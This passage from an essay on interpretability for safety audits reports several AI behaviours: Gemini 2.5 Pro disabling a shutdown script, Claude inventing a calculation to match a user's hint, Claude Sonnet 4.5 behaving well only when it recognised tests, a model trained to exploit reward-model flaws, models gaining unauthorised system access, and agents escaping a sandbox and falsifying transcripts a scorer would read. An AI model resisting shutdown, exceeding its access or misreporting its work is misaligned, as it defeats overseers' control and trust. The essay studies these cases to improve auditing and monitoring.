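The opposite mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for a task about which object is in which box. They then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. In the table, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

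| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each specialised one. You can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms, each of which is nearly useless for the other task.

This could also happen within a task, if a model handles some examples differently from others. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, checking whether the circuit for one variant also worked on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about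 the eighth.

Only the seven complete failures are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other. Still, a researcher who studied one variant and assumed that its circuit also covered the other would have been wrong in 100 of the 272 possible cases, or about 37%.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their estimated internal effects before looking for circuits. This separated different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs. But the circuits found afterward clearly covered different variants in only four of those seven pairs, compared with two with random grouping. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It is useful for finding signs that a dataset contains several mechanisms, but it can't yet determine how many.

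### Which causal evidence generalises

Lin and Liu's argument about stating assumptions concerns whether an experiment has established a cause at all. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask what else researchers need before they can extend the conclusion. They begin with three levels of causal question, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

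1. Association: does this activity tend to occur when the model refuses a request?
2. Intervention: does changing the activity change how often the model refuses?
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would the model have refused if the activity had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level. Even at the right level, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should claim only what all of those explanations have in common. If patching a set of heads changes the answer, every explanation that fits the result implies that those heads can affect the answer. Some also include other routes to the same answer, so the experiment doesn't justify calling the heads "the mechanism".

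Which explanations researchers can tell apart also depends on what they do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, testing the four-neuron network on the input 2 separated the explanations, which retesting the original four inputs could never have done.

In a review of 186 claims from 50 papers, the reviewers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, and the reviewers accept that the wording may only reflect habit in the field.

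Their third level seems less of an obstacle for language models than they suggest. Researchers can run the same prompt again with one internal value changed and observe directly what the model would have done, whereas doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But reaching the third level on one prompt doesn't show how the model would behave on prompts the researchers haven't run.

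Joshi and colleagues argue that whether an explanation is unique matters even to someone who only wants a method that works, such as one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Their reason is that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail in use. I think this logic is right. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed.

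But the mathematical guarantees they recommend depend on assumptions that may not hold for a large language model, and testing a method on new data is often the easier way to find out whether it generalises.

### From an existence proof to a general claim

To show that a mechanism is common, researchers would have to define a set of prompts in advance, draw from it at random, intervene on every prompt they draw, and report the failures. The numbers needn't be large. If the mechanism operates on 30 out of 30 random prompts, they can be 95% confident that it operates on at least 90% of the whole set, because

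$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

A single success on a random prompt would rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, and a success on a prompt chosen for its readable graph doesn't rule out even those.

Extending the claim to other models requires repeating the intervention in several model families, with a positive control in each. Without the control, a researcher who finds no effect can't tell whether the model lacks the mechanism or the method can't detect it.

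Completeness is harder to establish because it requires searching for rival explanations. Researchers can search again while penalising overlap with the circuit they already have, as Chen and colleagues did, and vary the settings they would otherwise pick by habit. When two explanations survive, the most useful experiment is to test the model on an input for which they predict different answers. Testing variants of the task also helps, since a circuit for the first object in a list may not work for the eighth.

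Anthropic could settle much of the question of how often Claude plans rhymes by running the whole-state swap at the line break, which other groups used on open models, on a random sample of poems. The share of poems in which the new rhyme appears would measure how often Claude relies on a plan at the line break. The swap doesn't depend on a transcoder having found the right features, so the measurement would include the half of the poems where the transcoder showed no plan.

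## What case studies can contribute to safety audits

Safety auditors try to find out whether a model has dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its users or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. A case study helps them if it traces a harmful behaviour to an internal cause or reveals a worrying cause behind a behaviour that looks harmless. Knowing how Claude adds two numbers, for example, doesn't help them much.

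Finding a fault tells an auditor much more than failing to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain fault. A search finds the fault a quarter of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm on 1% of models without it. If the search finds something, the probability of a fault rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.25}{0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.57.$$

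If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has a fault only falls from 5% to 3.8%. If the auditors add an intervention test that cuts false alarms to 0.1% without missing more faults, a positive finding raises the probability to 93%, but a search that finds nothing still leaves it at 3.8%. So a method that misses most faults can still provide convincing evidence of a fault, as long as it rarely raises false alarms, but it can't show that a model is safe.

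### A model trained to have a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an implanted fault. They used a procedure that Marks and colleagues had developed to give auditors a model to practise on. The procedure exploits reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers so that training can reinforce the high-scoring ones.

Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just separate habits.

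In the altered Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 assistant dialogues and in 1 of 100 controls. If the dialogues were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it is active in at least 97% of such dialogues, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$.

This result alone is only a correlation. The model could represent the flaws whenever it acts as the assistant, but not use that information. The researchers suppressed the related features, and the rate of one biased behaviour fell from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the features help cause that behaviour. The remaining 12% could come from a habit that doesn't depend on them, or from parts of the same mechanism that they don't capture.

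If a feature representing flaws in reward models is active in every dialogue, an auditor can treat it as a warning about the model as a whole, since an ordinary assistant has no obvious reason to represent those flaws when someone asks for a recipe. But the auditor can't use it to identify which answers are biased.

However, the researchers already knew the hidden goal and looked for features related to it. An auditor who had never heard of reward-model flaws might have noticed such a feature because it was always active, but this experiment didn't test that. Marks and colleagues ran a fairer test by asking researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Smith and colleagues praise this work but point out that the researchers received a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. They doubt that such a search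 would work on a real hidden goal. Agents with a natural language autoencoder later identified a planted goal of this kind without any training data, although the autoencoder had started as a copy of the altered model.

### Working backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions or faulty logic. This is useful only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

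Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the same intermediate value. In the first, Claude had to multiply $\sqrt{0.64}$ by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root is 0.8, and the attribution graph traced this value to features for 64 and for taking square roots. The written step was faithful, since Claude had found the root in roughly the way it claimed.

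In the second problem, Claude had to multiply $\cos(23423)$ by 5 and round down. The user added that they had got 4 by hand. Claude again wrote 0.8, this time as the value of the cosine. The graph traced this 0.8 to the user's 4 and to the coming multiplication by 5. Claude had worked backwards to find a value that would lead to the user's answer:

$$5x = 4, \qquad x = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. With radians, the final answer should be 3.

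Someone who read only the written working would have no reason to trust one 0.8 more than the other unless they checked the cosine. The graphs show where each value came from. But here too the researchers had a clear guess in advance, because they had written a problem that Claude couldn't easily solve and included an answer for it to copy. An auditor with the same guess could also test the model without looking inside it, by changing the user's answer from 4 to 3. If Claude works backwards, the supposed cosine should change from 0.8 to 0.6.

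The cosine case shows that a model can invent a calculation to justify an answer it was given, but not how often this happens. Nor does one faithful square root calculation show that Claude's written reasoning is usually faithful. For an auditor, the most worrying possibility is that a model writes a plausible argument for a decision it was going to make anyway. This would be harder to test by changing the hint, because the auditor might not know what had influenced the decision.

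### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Researchers may not need to trace a mechanism if they can test a suspicion by changing a few words in a prompt. This is one reason Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering during 2025, a change it announced that December. Smith and colleagues now recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as steering or reading the chain of thought, and developing complicated ones only when these fail.

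In one case study, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. It learned that the system would shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Tools for examining internal activity would have been expensive on such a large model, and the researchers stopped there because the simple approach had worked. In follow-up work by Palisade, another research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

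A second reason is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. At first they tried to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with few active features. They say they learned little from reconstruction scores about whether the tool was useful. They learned more by trying it on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false.

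The team now uses "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble a problem it expects with future ones. It also tries to spend no more than about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

The team's favourite example of this approach comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how the researchers recorded the model's activity on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, then steered the model by subtracting the difference from its activity during the tests. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders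 did no better than this single pair of prompts.

The 8% is hard to interpret by itself, because the subtracted vector might contain more than the recognition of tests. If it also contained a tendency to behave ethically, subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they say researchers need to check for it. Even so, the result shows that a score of 0% was not enough to call the model safe.

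Some critics object that choosing projects this way discourages important discoveries. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone planned for benefits within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Neither commenter establishes how many researchers should work on each kind of project, and Smith and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity.

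A better objection, based on the team's own results, is that simple methods will usually win if auditors measure tools mainly on known problems. Auditors might still need a different tool for a problem nobody has thought of. Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want. Researchers could subtract the model's recognition of tests only because someone had first suspected that the model recognised them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related argument that work on internal mechanisms has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't try to explain anything, so the work that survives may not produce understanding.

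Proxy tasks can avoid this if they hide the answer from the people being tested, as Marks and colleagues did with their implanted goal. But the task also has to resemble a real audit more closely than theirs did, which means leaving out the suspicious documents that participants could search.

### Anthropic's shift to monitoring and investigation

A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team's main focus had been fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research into how models think and generalise.

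Written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only the text will miss more of it. The cosine problem illustrates a different weakness of written reasoning, because the model wrote out its working but the working was misleading.

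Another reason is that developers now have real incidents to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic had left off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards in all of these tests. It blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

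To investigate such behaviour, researchers need to find its cause as well as record what happened. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (新浪网, 2026), the Chinese news site Sina's analysis of the update, describes the main steps. Researchers change the context to see what triggers the behaviour, run the model repeatedly from the same point, examine its internal activity, and try to locate the components responsible. AI agents have made some early progress on the last step.

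Investigating incidents is a promising use for case studies because it avoids some of their usual weaknesses. Investigators only need to show that a mechanism contributed to one event, not that it is common, and they start with a prompt on which the behaviour occurred. But long sessions with many tool calls are much harder to trace than a short factual question, and a mechanism that explains one incident may not explain the next.

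The main risk in Anthropic's new focus is that its monitors could be easy to read but wrong. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description. When Claude ignored a rigged calculator, researchers needed an attribution graph to support what the descriptions suggested about where its answer came from. If research into mechanisms falls too far behind, investigators will have fewer ways to make such checks. Anthropic still does that research, but it now competes with more urgent work.

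### The case for seeking full mechanisms

With a nearly complete account of a model, auditors who found no faults could be more confident that it had none. In the example at the start of this section, finding nothing in a search that detected a quarter of faults lowered the probability of a fault only from 5% to 3.8%. If the search detected 99% of faults, finding nothing would lower it to about 0.05%. No collection of separate case studies can provide this reassurance, because each leaves open whether the model contains some other mechanism that matters more.

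Complete explanations could also help when two models behave the same way for different reasons. One model might refuse a dangerous request because answering could cause harm, and another because it detects a test. Auditors can compare the models' behaviour only on inputs they have thought to try. If they fully understood both mechanisms, they could predict where the models would differ. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared four days after the DeepMind post, defends continuing to pursue complete explanations.

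No current method comes close to giving a complete account of a model. Smith and colleagues say that the error left by sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. They also suspect that a model's behaviour depends on a few prominent mechanisms and a long tail of messy rules. Researchers have had most of their successes with the prominent mechanisms. If a dangerous behaviour depended on the messy rules, an excellent account of everything else could still miss it. Wiblin writes in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. Cammarata's essay on clean neurons gives some reason for more optimism, but its idea is still a working hypothesis.

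Still, this objection is a better reason not to rely on full mechanisms in today's audits than to stop researching them. The field is also small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that it has the equivalent of 100–200 full-time workers. It seems reasonable for some of them to continue, especially at universities and non-profits that don't have to investigate incidents in commercial models. They should have to show progress on something other than reconstruction scores, such as predicting how a model will behave on an unfamiliar input.

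### What developers use now

The tools that developers run every day are simpler than attribution graphs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The first layer is a set of probes on the model's activity. A model then reviews the behaviour, an AI agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond.

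Harmful behaviour is rare, so it makes sense to follow probes with other checks. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a reviewer then dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, people have about 190 cases to examine, almost half of them harmful. The reviewer won't see the ten harmful sessions that the probe missed unless another monitor flags them.

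A probe can serve as an alarm if it distinguishes harmful sessions from harmless ones, even if it relies on a correlation rather than a cause. But the correlation may not hold in a new situation. A case study could help by testing whether the activity the probe detects also causes the harmful behaviour.

Anthropic also runs monitors in production that build on its tools for translating internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be worth running beside other monitors, since they may catch problems that leave no sign in the written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

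In practice, auditors may not be able to use these tools. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

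Henry sees the incident as an argument for reading internal activity, but it also supports using the simple tools that already exist. OpenAI says its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Still, the falsified transcripts show why investigators would want a second source of evidence. Investigators couldn't get this from the main model involved, because METR had no way to query it and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either. To trace what a model was doing in an incident, investigators would need its developer to keep the model available or to have recorded its internal activity at the time.
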